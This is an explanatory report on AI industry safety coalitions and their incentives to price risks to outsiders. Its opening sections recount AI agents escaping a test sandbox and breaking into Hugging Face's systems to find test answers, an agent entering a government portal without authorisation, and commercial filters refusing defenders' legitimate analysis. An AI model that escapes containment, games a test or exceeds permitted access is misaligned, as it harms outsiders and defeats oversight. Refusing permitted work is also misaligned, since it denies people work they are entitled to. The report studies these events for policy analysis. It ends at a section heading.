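# Industry Coalitions for Frontier AI Safety and Their Incentives to Account for External Risks

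## What are AI safety coalitions, and what does it mean to internalise a risk?

An industry coalition for AI safety is a joint body or agreement through which competing developers coordinate their safety practices. These developers, of which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known, train frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Some coalitions do little more than exchange research, while others, still being planned, would set testing standards and accredit auditors. Supporters expect coalitions to reduce dangers that no single company has enough reason to reduce alone. Whether they can do so depends largely on who suffers when something goes wrong, which a break-in in July 2026 illustrates on a small scale.

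### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off some of the safeguards used in its public products and ran the test in an environment meant to be isolated from the internet. AI agents, which are models that act over many steps without a person directing each one, escaped that environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in search of the answers to the test. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) dates the intrusion to 11–13 July and OpenAI's first suspicion to 19 July. By then Hugging Face had found the intruders, shut them out, told law enforcement and published a notice, without knowing whose agents they were. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that its own test was the source.

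Hugging Face had no part in deciding to run that test, but it did the repairs. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists closing the weaknesses, replacing credentials and bringing in outside forensic specialists. According to Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*, which summarises a post-mortem by the Cloud Security Alliance, the company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure because its staff could not always tell hostile code from harmless remnants of the test. Hugging Face advised its users to replace their own access tokens, and OpenAI later found that its agents had also got into accounts on four other services. Safety filters added to Hugging Face's work. The commercial models it first tried for its analysis refused the material because their filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so the company had to use an open-weight model, one whose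 trained parameters anyone can download and run.

OpenAI's decision imposed what economists call an external risk, or externality, on Hugging Face. An external risk is expected harm that falls on people other than the one whose decision causes it. Expected harm is the sum of the harm from each possible outcome multiplied by its probability. By this definition, the external risk existed on the day OpenAI set up the test, and it would have existed even if the agents had stayed where they were.

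A company internalises a harm when it counts that harm as a cost in its own decisions. It may do this because it bears the harm itself, because somebody makes it pay, or because the people in charge care about the victims. All three reasons applied in July, to different degrees.

OpenAI certainly bore some cost. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) reports that it spent 3 million hours of specialised chip time on its investigation, worth between $4 million and $15 million, though it may have moved that computing power from its research budget. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public, when a damaged reputation is expensive. The law firm Holland & Knight adds that OpenAI paused some of its training and its work on its next model, Astra, which probably cost more than the investigation. OpenAI faced less pressure from others to pay. Hugging Face's chief executive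 decided not to sue, according to TechSpot. Forlini notes that hacking another company is a felony when a person does it, but the law is unclear on whether AI agents count as an extension of the company that runs them. As for whether OpenAI cared, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

These costs internalise risk poorly for two reasons. They came after the decision, so they could influence it only if OpenAI had foreseen them. They also bear no fixed relation to the damage. OpenAI investigated by searching its own logs, which might have cost about the same if the agents had entered a hospital's network, where the harm could have been far worse. An unpriced risk is the part of a risk that never becomes a cost to the decision maker.

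### Harm to rivals and harm to outsiders

External risks affect two groups, which differ in what they can do about them. The first is other developers. When one company has a serious accident, customers may lose trust in the whole industry, and governments may impose rules on every company. The second is outsiders, meaning people and organisations harmed by AI who are not developers. Hugging Face is an outsider because it hosts models but does not train frontier ones.

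A single incident can harm both outsiders and other AI developers. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal for health statistics. The public did not learn of it until the prime minister disclosed it on 23 September. The outsiders here were the Australian state and its citizens. In November the government published a review of the incident. On the same day, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), it announced plans for binding safety rules, a new regulator and significant penalties. The rules would apply to every frontier AI company that wants to operate in the country, so the breach stands to impose costs on OpenAI's rivals, even if the rules are overdue.

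Rivals can defend themselves by bargaining with the careless company, refusing to cooperate with it, or forming a coalition with standards written into its terms. Most outsiders have no comparable defences. Hugging Face was an unusually strong outsider, with its own security team, a public platform and a chief executive whom journalists call for comment. Even so, it did not know which company's model was responsible until OpenAI told it. A clinic whose records leaked, or a person who lost savings to an automated attack, would also have trouble finding out. An agreement among developers would include the rivals but not the outsiders, and how much of the outsiders' harm it would count is a separate question.

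### Why developers who want safety may still cut corners

Suppose there are only two developers, A and B, ignoring outsiders for now. The numbers here are invented and represent expected yearly profit in billions of dollars. Each company earns 10 before any safety costs. Being careful costs 3 in staff, computing power and delayed releases. A company that cuts corners saves that 3 but causes expected losses of 2 to itself and 2 to its rival, through accidents that drive away customers and bring stricter rules for both.

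| Invented numbers | B is careful | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A earns 7, B earns 7 | A earns 5, B earns 8 |
| **A cuts corners** | A earns 8, B earns 5 | A earns 6, B earns 6 |

If B is careful, A earns 7 by being careful too and 8 by cutting corners. If B cuts corners, A earns 5 by being careful and 6 by cutting corners. Whatever B does, A gains 1 by cutting corners, because it saves 3 and bears only 2 of the 4 in losses it causes. B faces the same choice, so both cut corners and earn 6, although both would be better off if they were careful and earned 7.

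This is a collective action problem, in which everyone in a group would be better off if all of them did something, yet each has a reason not to. Game theorists call the two-player version a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applies the term to the leading AI companies. More than 1,200 of their employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a deliberate slowdown. The signatories cited "intense competitive pressure" as the reason no company could slow down by itself. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports experts' view that a company that slows down alone risks losing ground to less cautious rivals.

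The conclusion depends on the numbers. If a careless company caused itself a loss of 4 instead of 2, cutting corners would save it 3 but lose it 4, so each company would be careful out of self-interest and there would be no dilemma. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, holds a similar view. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that he argued in September that developers already have strong natural incentives to move at a safe pace.

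The July incident gives some evidence against him. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told Forlini that he was not sure why any frontier developer would fail to monitor its agents' logs constantly, which he considers a basic precaution. If it is that basic and OpenAI was not doing enough of it, OpenAI's self-interest was not a sufficient motive. But companies also make mistakes, and TechSpot notes that the case for an industry-wide response is weaker if the failure was only operational. In September, Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all confirmed that agents had escaped from test environments, which made it harder to explain the problem as one company's failure.

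Even so, companies can share a failure without competitive pressure being the cause. Perhaps nobody yet knows how to contain such agents reliably. The security experts in Forlini's article lean toward this explanation, and they expect more incidents because advanced AI systems are so hard to control. A coalition's response should depend on the cause. Companies that know how to be careful but skimp on it need an agreement that holds them to the expense, while companies that don't know how need research, which has its own incentive problem.

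### Safety knowledge as a public good

A public good, such as a lighthouse, is something one person can use without leaving less for others, and it is hard to prevent anyone from using it. Published safety knowledge has both properties. During the July incident, OpenAI's agents found a flaw in widely available software, and OpenAI reported it to the maker. Once the maker fixes the flaw, everyone who installs the fix is safer, including competitors who contributed nothing.

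Whoever produces such knowledge pays the whole cost and receives a fraction of the benefit. Suppose that a reliable method for containing agents would cost 3 to develop and be worth 2 to each of the two developers from the table (the numbers are again invented). Together they would gain 1 by developing it, but neither will pay for it alone, and each would gain if the other did. Benefiting from safety that others pay for, without contributing, is called free riding. With five developers, the method would be worth 10 to the industry and still only 2 to any one company, so the net benefit lost when nobody develops it grows with the number of companies that could have shared the cost.

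Unlike the light from a lighthouse, a developer's findings can be kept from others. Secrecy stops rivals from benefiting, which restores some of the reward for doing the research but leaves everybody else less safe. Delangue concluded that no single company working in secret will solve AI safety. His company's business is sharing models openly, so he has a stake in that conclusion, but the arithmetic above independently supports it. Complete openness would also be a mistake, because a precise account of how a defence failed is useful to attackers too. A coalition can partly address both problems by splitting the cost of research and letting companies share sensitive findings among themselves before anyone publishes them.

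### Between company policy and law

Coalitions fall between rules that a company writes for itself and rules that a state imposes. All the leading developers have their own safety policies, but their weakness is that each company interprets its own. OpenAI, for example, has pledged to pause development at the "critical" tier of risk in its policy until it can build better controls. Nolan writes that several outside experts thought the Hugging Face incident might have reached that tier, but the judgement was OpenAI's, and by late July the company had not confirmed it either way.

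Law binds companies whether they agree or not, and it can give outsiders a voice through their representatives, but it is slow. In early December 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious bills on frontier AI before the US Congress. Each would set up a regulator with power to block dangerous models, but none had become law.

Arrangements in the middle ground differ mainly in who can punish a breach. A forum for sharing research does not punish its members. A self-regulatory organisation is an industry-run body that writes rules for its members and can discipline them. Under co-regulation, a public authority supervises the industry's rules or can enforce them. Self-regulation and co-regulation are often combined. The model that AI companies cite most often is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices American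 brokers, is funded by the industry and is overseen by the US government.

### A short history

In 2016 Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI, the first joint body of the large AI companies. It soon admitted charities and academics and published general guidance on responsible practice. In July 2023 Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft set up the Frontier Model Forum, which focuses more narrowly on the safety of the most capable models. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish safety frameworks stating which risks they would treat as intolerable.

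Calls for firmer oversight multiplied in 2026. In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA to examine frontier models before release. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that the chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the idea within a day. Dario Amodei of Anthropic shared the aim but had argued in June for a federal agency with legal power to stop unsafe models. After the Hugging Face incident and the "Pacing the Frontier" statement, Amodei published an essay on 12 September urging the industry to slow down until safety research could catch up, a policy now known as pacing. Sam Altman and Elon Musk joined the call the same day.

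On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with its competitors on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that the companies had at first wanted federal oversight. They changed course partly because of events in Washington. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, by 李 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, relays reporting by The Information that a White House plan for a public-private regulator stalled after Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further. They planned to launch the new authority at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The White House has meanwhile given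 frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

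## How are the existing and planned coalitions designed?

The planned authority would add to at least four arrangements in which leading developers have already made joint safety promises. The Frontier Model Forum is an organisation with a director and a budget. The Seoul commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Paris call for AI safety and security are texts that companies signed. How far any of them can change a developer's behaviour depends on who may join, who governs and funds it, which risks it covers, what members must do, who checks compliance, and what happens to members that don't comply.

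### The Frontier Model Forum

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, and these six are still its members. According to the Forum's *Membership* page, an applicant must prove that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, and commit to funding the Forum's work for at least three years. It must also have a track record of safety. That means publicly acknowledging that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, publishing its guidelines for handling those risks, supporting outside research, and having a review process that could lead it to delay or suspend a release.

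The capability test is fairly generous. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months. A company several months behind the leaders can therefore qualify, and the Forum chose the definition so that more companies could contribute. Elon Musk's xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia both signed the White House Accord but are not members of the Forum.

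The Forum is legally an American trade association, although it does not lobby. Chris Meserole, its executive director, answers to a board on which each member company has one representative. Four of the six representatives named in the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) hold policy or public affairs posts at their companies, and no outsider has a seat. Members' fees fund the Forum entirely and brought in $3 million in the 2025 financial year, up from $2 million the year before. That is about half a million dollars per member, less than the value of the chip time OpenAI used to investigate the Hugging Face incident.

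Most of the Forum's work concerns risks to the public, chiefly from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks. In March 2025 its six members signed an agreement to share information about these risks. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page lists the three categories it covers. Vulnerabilities are flaws in a model or its safeguards, including jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Threats are attempts to steal a model or tamper with it. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as carrying out cyberattacks or operating without human direction.

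By February 2026, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, members had used the agreement to exchange security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. They had also used this material to write guidance on requests that could help either a legitimate researcher or an attacker. Sharing is voluntary and the Forum published no figures with the update, so outsiders cannot tell whether members share most of what they find or only what does them little harm to reveal.

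Non-members were not yet receiving anything. The Forum planned to test sharing with them, starting with other frontier developers, which would still leave out a company like Hugging Face. Even under the agreement, Hugging Face could not have learned whose agents had broken in, because OpenAI did not yet know that they were its own.

Members also share the cost of research through the $12 million AI Safety Fund, which the four founders set up in late 2023 with philanthropic partners, including Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The Forum has run the fund directly since its first manager, the Meridian Institute, announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The fund's first round of grants gave $4 million to 12 recipients, and a second, in November 2025, gave more than $5.2 million to 11. One grantee, SecureBio, built a 322-question test of how well a model can help with practical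 problems in virus research. Safety teams, regulators and academics can all use it, whether or not they paid. Another grantee, Nemesys Insights, wrote about 1,000 prompts for testing whether models would assist with bacterial weapons, and was checking whether publishing them would be dangerous. The fund shows that rivals will share the cost of research whose results none of them would keep private, though the amounts are small and philanthropists supplied part of them.

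The rest of the Frontier Model Forum's output is written guidance. Its *Publications* page listed 18 issue briefs and five technical reports by the end of July 2026. The technical reports explain how to assess a model's capabilities, set thresholds for unacceptable risk, reduce risks, use outside assessors and manage cyber risks. Some briefs record agreements among competitors that would be hard to reach in public. One sorts the results of biological safety tests into those a company should publish, those it should show only to trusted experts and those it should keep private. Another describes an emerging consensus on how capable a model must be in biology before it needs further assessment or stronger safeguards.

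Members have no stated duty to follow the Forum's guidance. The Forum published a brief on security practices for AI agents on 3 June 2026, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face a little over five weeks later. The brief may well have been sound, but the published conditions require members only to pay fees and take part in workshops and activities. A company supplies evidence of its safety practices when it applies, and the conditions provide for no later inspections or penalties.

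### The Seoul commitments

Joining the Forum requires money and evidence, while the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made in Seoul in May 2024, required only a signature and attracted a wider group. Besides Zhipu AI and the main American developers, the sixteen signatories included Samsung and Naver of South Korea, Mistral AI of France and G42 of the United Arab Emirates.

The signatories' safety frameworks were due before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Each framework was to set the thresholds at which risks became intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below its threshold. On paper this is the strictest promise in any existing arrangement, since it could stop a model altogether.

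In practice, each company decides where its thresholds lie and whether a model has crossed one, as OpenAI was the only judge of its "critical" tier in July. A signatory that sets a high threshold can meet its commitments while taking risks that another would refuse.

The commitments have no secretariat, budget or inspector. They grew out of a series of government summits, and the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* groups them with the network of government AI safety institutes and the international scientific report on AI safety. Anthropic, a signatory, welcomed the companies' plans at the time of the Paris summit but argued that governments needed to enforce transparency about the plans and help outside evaluators measure the risks. This gap in enforcement and measurement is real, but a legal duty to publish would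 burden Anthropic less than a rival starting from nothing, because Anthropic had published its own framework in September 2023, before any other company.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is his administration's new name for AI in general. The six were the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI (which the White House now lists as SpaceX) and Nvidia, and the president of OpenAI. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but did not sign, which leaves two members of the Frontier Model Forum outside the Accord.

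*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the one-page document as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. These form four layers. First, a company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, paying particular attention to cyberattacks and to biological and chemical threats. Second, an internal team tests whether that monitoring works. Third, an external auditor or evaluator examines the same controls. Fourth, an independent committee of the company's board receives both sets of findings and makes sure the problems get fixed.

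The signatories also promised to ensure that their models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. OpenAI's agents did this in July. If the four layers had been in place and working, the monitoring should have raised an alarm when the agents left their test environment. Ideally, the internal team or the auditor would already have found any weakness that could keep the monitoring from doing so.

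How well this works depends heavily on the auditor. Each company hires its own, and according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or testing method. Two auditors could therefore apply quite different tests and both report no problems. An auditor that wants to keep its client also has some reason to be lenient. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards, which could make the tests more consistent but would not remove this incentive.

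On 3 December, members of Trump's AI task force met the six companies and set deadlines, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process for implementing its controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The wording for the top layer is looser, because the companies only "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same date. The deadlines still make the Accord easier to check than the Seoul commitments, since anyone can see on 1 January whether a company has named an auditor.

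Nobody can sue a company for missing the Accord's commitments, though Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The text leaves open the possibility that its measures will become law, which gives the companies some reason to make the voluntary version look adequate. The mild terms may also explain why Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang signed after opposing a new regulator. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports Meta's position that each company takes responsibility for the safety of its own products, which is mostly what the Accord asks companies to do.

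### The Paris call

The Accord is between one government and companies based in its territory. Six weeks later, French president Emmanuel Macron brought together a more international group. On 9 November 2026, the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the Paris call for AI safety and security with ten companies. The companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) also lists four civil-society signatories: LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and the French research institute Ifri. Anyone else can still sign.

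Not all of these companies are frontier developers. Black Forest Labs makes image generators, and Synthesia makes videos with artificial presenters. Hugging Face signed alongside OpenAI, so at least one outsider that was harmed has a voice. But several of the most important companies and states are missing. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign, according to the Canadian technology news site BetaKit. The US treasury secretary took part in the meeting, as did the leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, whose countries are also not among the six signatories.

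The promises are broader than those in the Accord. Developers agreed to inform the public about their systems' capabilities, limitations and known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate the systems, build in ways to shut them down, and strengthen internal oversight. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that the evaluations will focus on malicious use, especially for cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, and on scenarios where people lose control of an AI system. Signatories also agreed to strengthen early warnings and the reporting of serious incidents.

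Governments also promised to open confidential channels through which employees can report systemic risks without fear of retaliation, and to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders. The liability promise directly concerns outsiders because it is about who compensates them. An agreement among developers alone could not have included it, because a company cannot make that promise on a government's behalf.

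Checks would use a common evaluation framework, which the signatories intend to build on existing work by a network of government AI institutes. They agreed to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in one public repository. If they do, a customer or a journalist could compare different companies' models, which the Accord's separate audits do not allow. A company with poor results would then risk losing business, even without a formal penalty.

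So far the repository is only an intention. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) found neither a timetable nor sanctions in the French presidency's communiqué. The governments at the meeting also differed on what should follow. Britain intends to raise the subject when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027, while Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could monitor models in different ways.

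### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) began as a proposal for a body backed by the American government. Demis Hassabis's July 2026 proposal for testing models before release left open whether the body would be a partnership between government and industry or a self-regulatory organisation like FINRA. In a passage quoted by The Straits Times, Hassabis wrote that funding would need to be "substantial", because the testers would need first-rate staff and a lot of computing power, and that it would probably come mostly from industry. On that view, a body with the Forum's $3 million a year could not do the testing.

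The White House drafted an executive order, but according to Stan it did not win enough support inside the administration. After the plan for a partnership stalled, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic went ahead without the government, as The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported on 24 September. Some of their representatives still hope for a relationship with the government later, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*. Until then, SAFA would have no public authority behind it to compel unwilling developers to take part.

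Four tasks are planned for it, and most of them address a weakness in the arrangements that already exist:

- **Testing.** SAFA would support outside organisations that test models before release.
- **Incident reporting.** It would write rules for reporting safety and security incidents. The companies could have used such rules in July, when more than a week passed between the break-in and OpenAI's acknowledgement.
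- **Voluntary commitments.** It would define how the promises that developers have already made should work in practice. A shared definition would make it harder for each company to be the only judge of its own thresholds.
- **Auditors.** It would set the qualifications of independent auditors, on which the Accord's signatories have no common rule.

The working group had not decided whether SAFA should also test models itself. The US government already has a testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Department of Commerce. Some members thought CAISI lacked the resources to examine frontier models thoroughly and wanted SAFA to run additional tests. Others saw a risk of duplicating CAISI's work, and the group had not agreed how to divide testing between the two. If SAFA only set standards and certified auditors, it would have no test evidence of its own and would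 have to rely on other organisations' findings, including those of auditors the developers pay.

Membership is also open. 李 reports that the group did not expect the first round of assessments to include Meta or most developers of open-weight models, although their models could come under the standards once they reached a certain level of capability. SAFA would write the benchmarks that determine which models need assessment, so three companies would help decide which of their competitors must submit to testing. Some people in the industry fear that this would create a barrier to entry, especially for open-weight developers with no part in writing the standards. Aiden Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, objected before the plan was public that the dispute over guardrails was about "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting". His company later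 signed the Paris call, so he evidently does not object to every joint commitment.

The companies have not set out any enforcement powers for the new body. FINRA can fine a broker or expel it from the industry, and a body that copied FINRA's structure without those powers would be closer to the Frontier Model Forum. All three companies belong to the Forum. One plausible reason they did not strengthen it instead is that Meta has a seat on its board and Zuckerberg opposes industry-wide coordination, though none of them has given this reason. They also plan for the new body to be more active than the Forum, with a direct part in testing and evaluation. One person who had worked with the Forum was sceptical of the whole effort and told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by founding another organisation.

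The choice of leaders will give some indication of how independent SAFA is meant to be. The names under discussion for chief executive included Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under Joe Biden. Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, was on a list of possible chairs. Two possible scientific advisers have ties to organisations that SAFA would deal with. Beth Barnes runs METR, a non-profit third-party evaluator, which tests developers' models or checks their safety practices from outside. Paul Christiano sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and advises CAISI. Such ties are hard to avoid in a field with few experts, but SAFA would need rules on conflicts of interest. In late September the working group was still settling these appointments and had not formally approached everyone on its list.

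### Amodei's plan for slowing down

All of these arrangements concern how carefully a company develops AI. Apart from the Seoul promise to stop when a risk becomes intolerable, they let each company decide how fast to develop it. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) is about speed, and it proposes a sequence of commitments, some by companies and some by governments, rather than a new organisation.

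Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down. First, AI has been improving much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, and he fears that this progress could outpace people's ability to understand and control them. Second, although the Hugging Face incident did little economic damage, he worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. This forecast is his own judgement, and the essay's case for urgency depends heavily on it.

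His plan has three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access like that of an employee, so that they can verify its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for others, and Amodei called on governments to require it of its rivals.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some forms of this would be legally difficult and would need government support.
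3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible, and take seriously the problem of verifying that everyone complies.

The steps need not happen in order, but the first makes the others more credible, because a company has little reason to slow down because of a rival's unverified promise. The second step is much harder than the first. A company can bear the burden of admitting evaluators whatever its rivals do, but it faces a prisoner's dilemma when deciding whether to slow down. That would explain why Amodei made the first commitment alone and left the second to an agreement.

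Under pacing, companies could continue training but would take enough time to make their models safe, and third-party evaluators would confirm that they had. Amodei thinks that a pause would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to show the behaviour that now worries him. He believes that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the danger, but this depends on whether lessons from today's models carry over to much stronger ones, which is uncertain. He also expects developers to be able to slow down together without losing their commercial advantage, which makes the plan easier for the leading companies to accept but gives companies behind them a reason to distrust it.

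### The arrangements compared

Anthropic and OpenAI take part in all five arrangements, and Google takes part in all but the Paris call. Meta belongs to the Forum and signed the Seoul commitments and the Accord. Only the Seoul commitments have a Chinese signatory. None of the four existing arrangements has a published penalty for members that break their promises.

| | Frontier Model Forum | Seoul commitments | White House Accord | Paris call | SAFA (planned) |
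|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who may join** | Frontier developers with a safety record; six members | Companies that sign; sixteen at the start | Frontier AI companies; six signed | Open to new signatories; ten companies, six states and four civil-society groups so far | Undecided; Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are the planners |
| **Who governs and pays** | A board of members' representatives; members' fees | No governing body; each company bears its own costs | No governing body; companies meet regularly and a White House task force follows progress | No governing body yet; signatories plan a framework for cooperation | Leaders under discussion; no government oversight |
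| **Which risks** | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks | Severe risks, with thresholds that each company sets | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, models entering systems in unintended ways | Malicious use and loss of control | Safety and security of frontier models; exact scope undecided |
| **What members must do** | Pay fees and take part in activities; sharing information is voluntary | Publish a safety framework; stop if risks stay intolerable | Set up controls, an internal team, an external auditor and a board committee | Disclose risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents, be able to shut systems down | Follow standards on testing, incident reports and audits, if they are adopted |
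| **Who checks** | The Forum, when a company applies | Each company itself | An auditor that the company hires, and its own board | Independent experts, under a framework still to be built | Accredited auditors and outside testers; perhaps SAFA itself |
| **What happens after a failure** | No published penalty | No penalty | No legal penalty; the measures may later become law | No sanctions announced | Undecided |

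## Which risks does a coalition have a reason to price?

Every existing arrangement that names specific risks mentions weapons or cyberattacks, and none mentions unemployment. Much of this pattern follows from who gets hurt. A developer weighs the cost of a safety measure against the share of the harm that it would otherwise suffer itself. A coalition can weigh that cost against its members' combined losses, but this still leaves out losses to people outside the coalition.

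### The share-of-harm rule

Suppose that a safety measure costs C and reduces expected harm worldwide by H. Each developer internalises some fraction of that harm, its share s. Whether the measure goes ahead depends on who decides:

- A lone developer takes the measure if s × H is greater than C.
- A coalition that acts as one adds up its members' shares, and takes the measure if the total share × H is greater than C.
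- A decision maker who counted the harm to everybody would take it if H is greater than C.

In this example with invented numbers, five developers each bear 3% of the harm that any of them causes. One of them could take a measure that costs it $5 billion and reduces expected harm worldwide by $100 billion. Alone, it would refuse, because its own share of the avoided harm is only $3 billion. The five together would accept, because their combined share is $15 billion. If the measure cost $20 billion, the five would also refuse, although its net benefit to the world would be $80 billion.

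| Cost of the measure (invented numbers) | One developer alone | Five developers acting as one | The world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $3 billion | Takes it | Take it | Gains |
| $3 billion to $15 billion | Refuses | Take it | Gains |
| $15 billion to $100 billion | Refuses | Refuse | Would gain |
| Over $100 billion | Refuses | Refuse | Would lose |

The coalition changes the outcome only for measures that cost between $3 billion and $15 billion. Measures that cost between $15 billion and $100 billion are worth taking, but no combination of these five companies has a financial reason to take them.

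To act as one, the companies also have to agree on who pays. In the $5 billion case, the company that takes the measure loses $2 billion unless the others contribute. If each of the other four gave it $1 billion, all five would pay $1 billion each and benefit by $3 billion each. Or all five could take similar measures, so that each pays $5 billion and avoids $15 billion of harm. Under either arrangement, each company would still be tempted to free-ride.

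A coalition can reduce what a safety measure costs its members, as well as increase the harm they take into account. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written while all three worked at OpenAI, explains why careful development is expensive for a company in a race. The company must pay for testing and may also lose the advantages of being first, such as early access to scarce data and researchers, and customers who find it costly to switch. But the members as a group lose nothing when business moves from one of them to another. If $8 billion of the $20 billion cost were sales that would pass to the other four developers, the coalition's own cost would be only $12 billion, and it would accept the measure. Cooperation therefore matters most for measures such as delaying a release, which would ruin a company acting alone but may cost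 little if everyone waits. The paper adds that being first is not always an advantage, because latecomers can copy the leader's work. If the advantage is small in AI, the pressure to cut corners is weaker too.

A coalition also has little reason to count the losses of customers who have to wait for a delayed product. It can therefore be too cautious when others bear the losses from its caution. The filters that stopped Hugging Face from analysing the July break-in with commercial models are a small example, because their makers did not bear the loss of the defenders' time.

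### How the share varies from risk to risk

The share of harm a real developer bears varies by risk, rather than staying at 3%. It is close to the whole for some risks and negative for others, where members profit from what hurts outsiders. The table shows the rule's predictions for a coalition that includes every frontier developer. Real coalitions are smaller, so they take less of the harm into account.

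| Risk | Who bears most of it | What a full coalition would count | Written scope of the joint bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared loss of public trust | Developers | Nearly all the lost business | Not listed as a risk, but a stated purpose of the White House Accord |
| Loss of control | Everyone, including developers | A share that shrinks as the disaster grows | Paris call in full; Forum and Accord in part |
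| Help with biological weapons | The public | Few of the deaths, much of the political reaction | Forum, Accord and Paris call |
| Cyberattacks on outsiders | Whoever is attacked | Little, unless the attack is large or well known | Forum, Accord and Paris call |
| Job loss | Displaced workers | Roughly nothing | None |
| Concentration of power | Citizens, customers and smaller companies | Less than nothing, if members gain the power | None |
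| Harm abroad | People in other countries | Whatever those countries can make members pay | A promise about liability in the Paris call |

### Public trust

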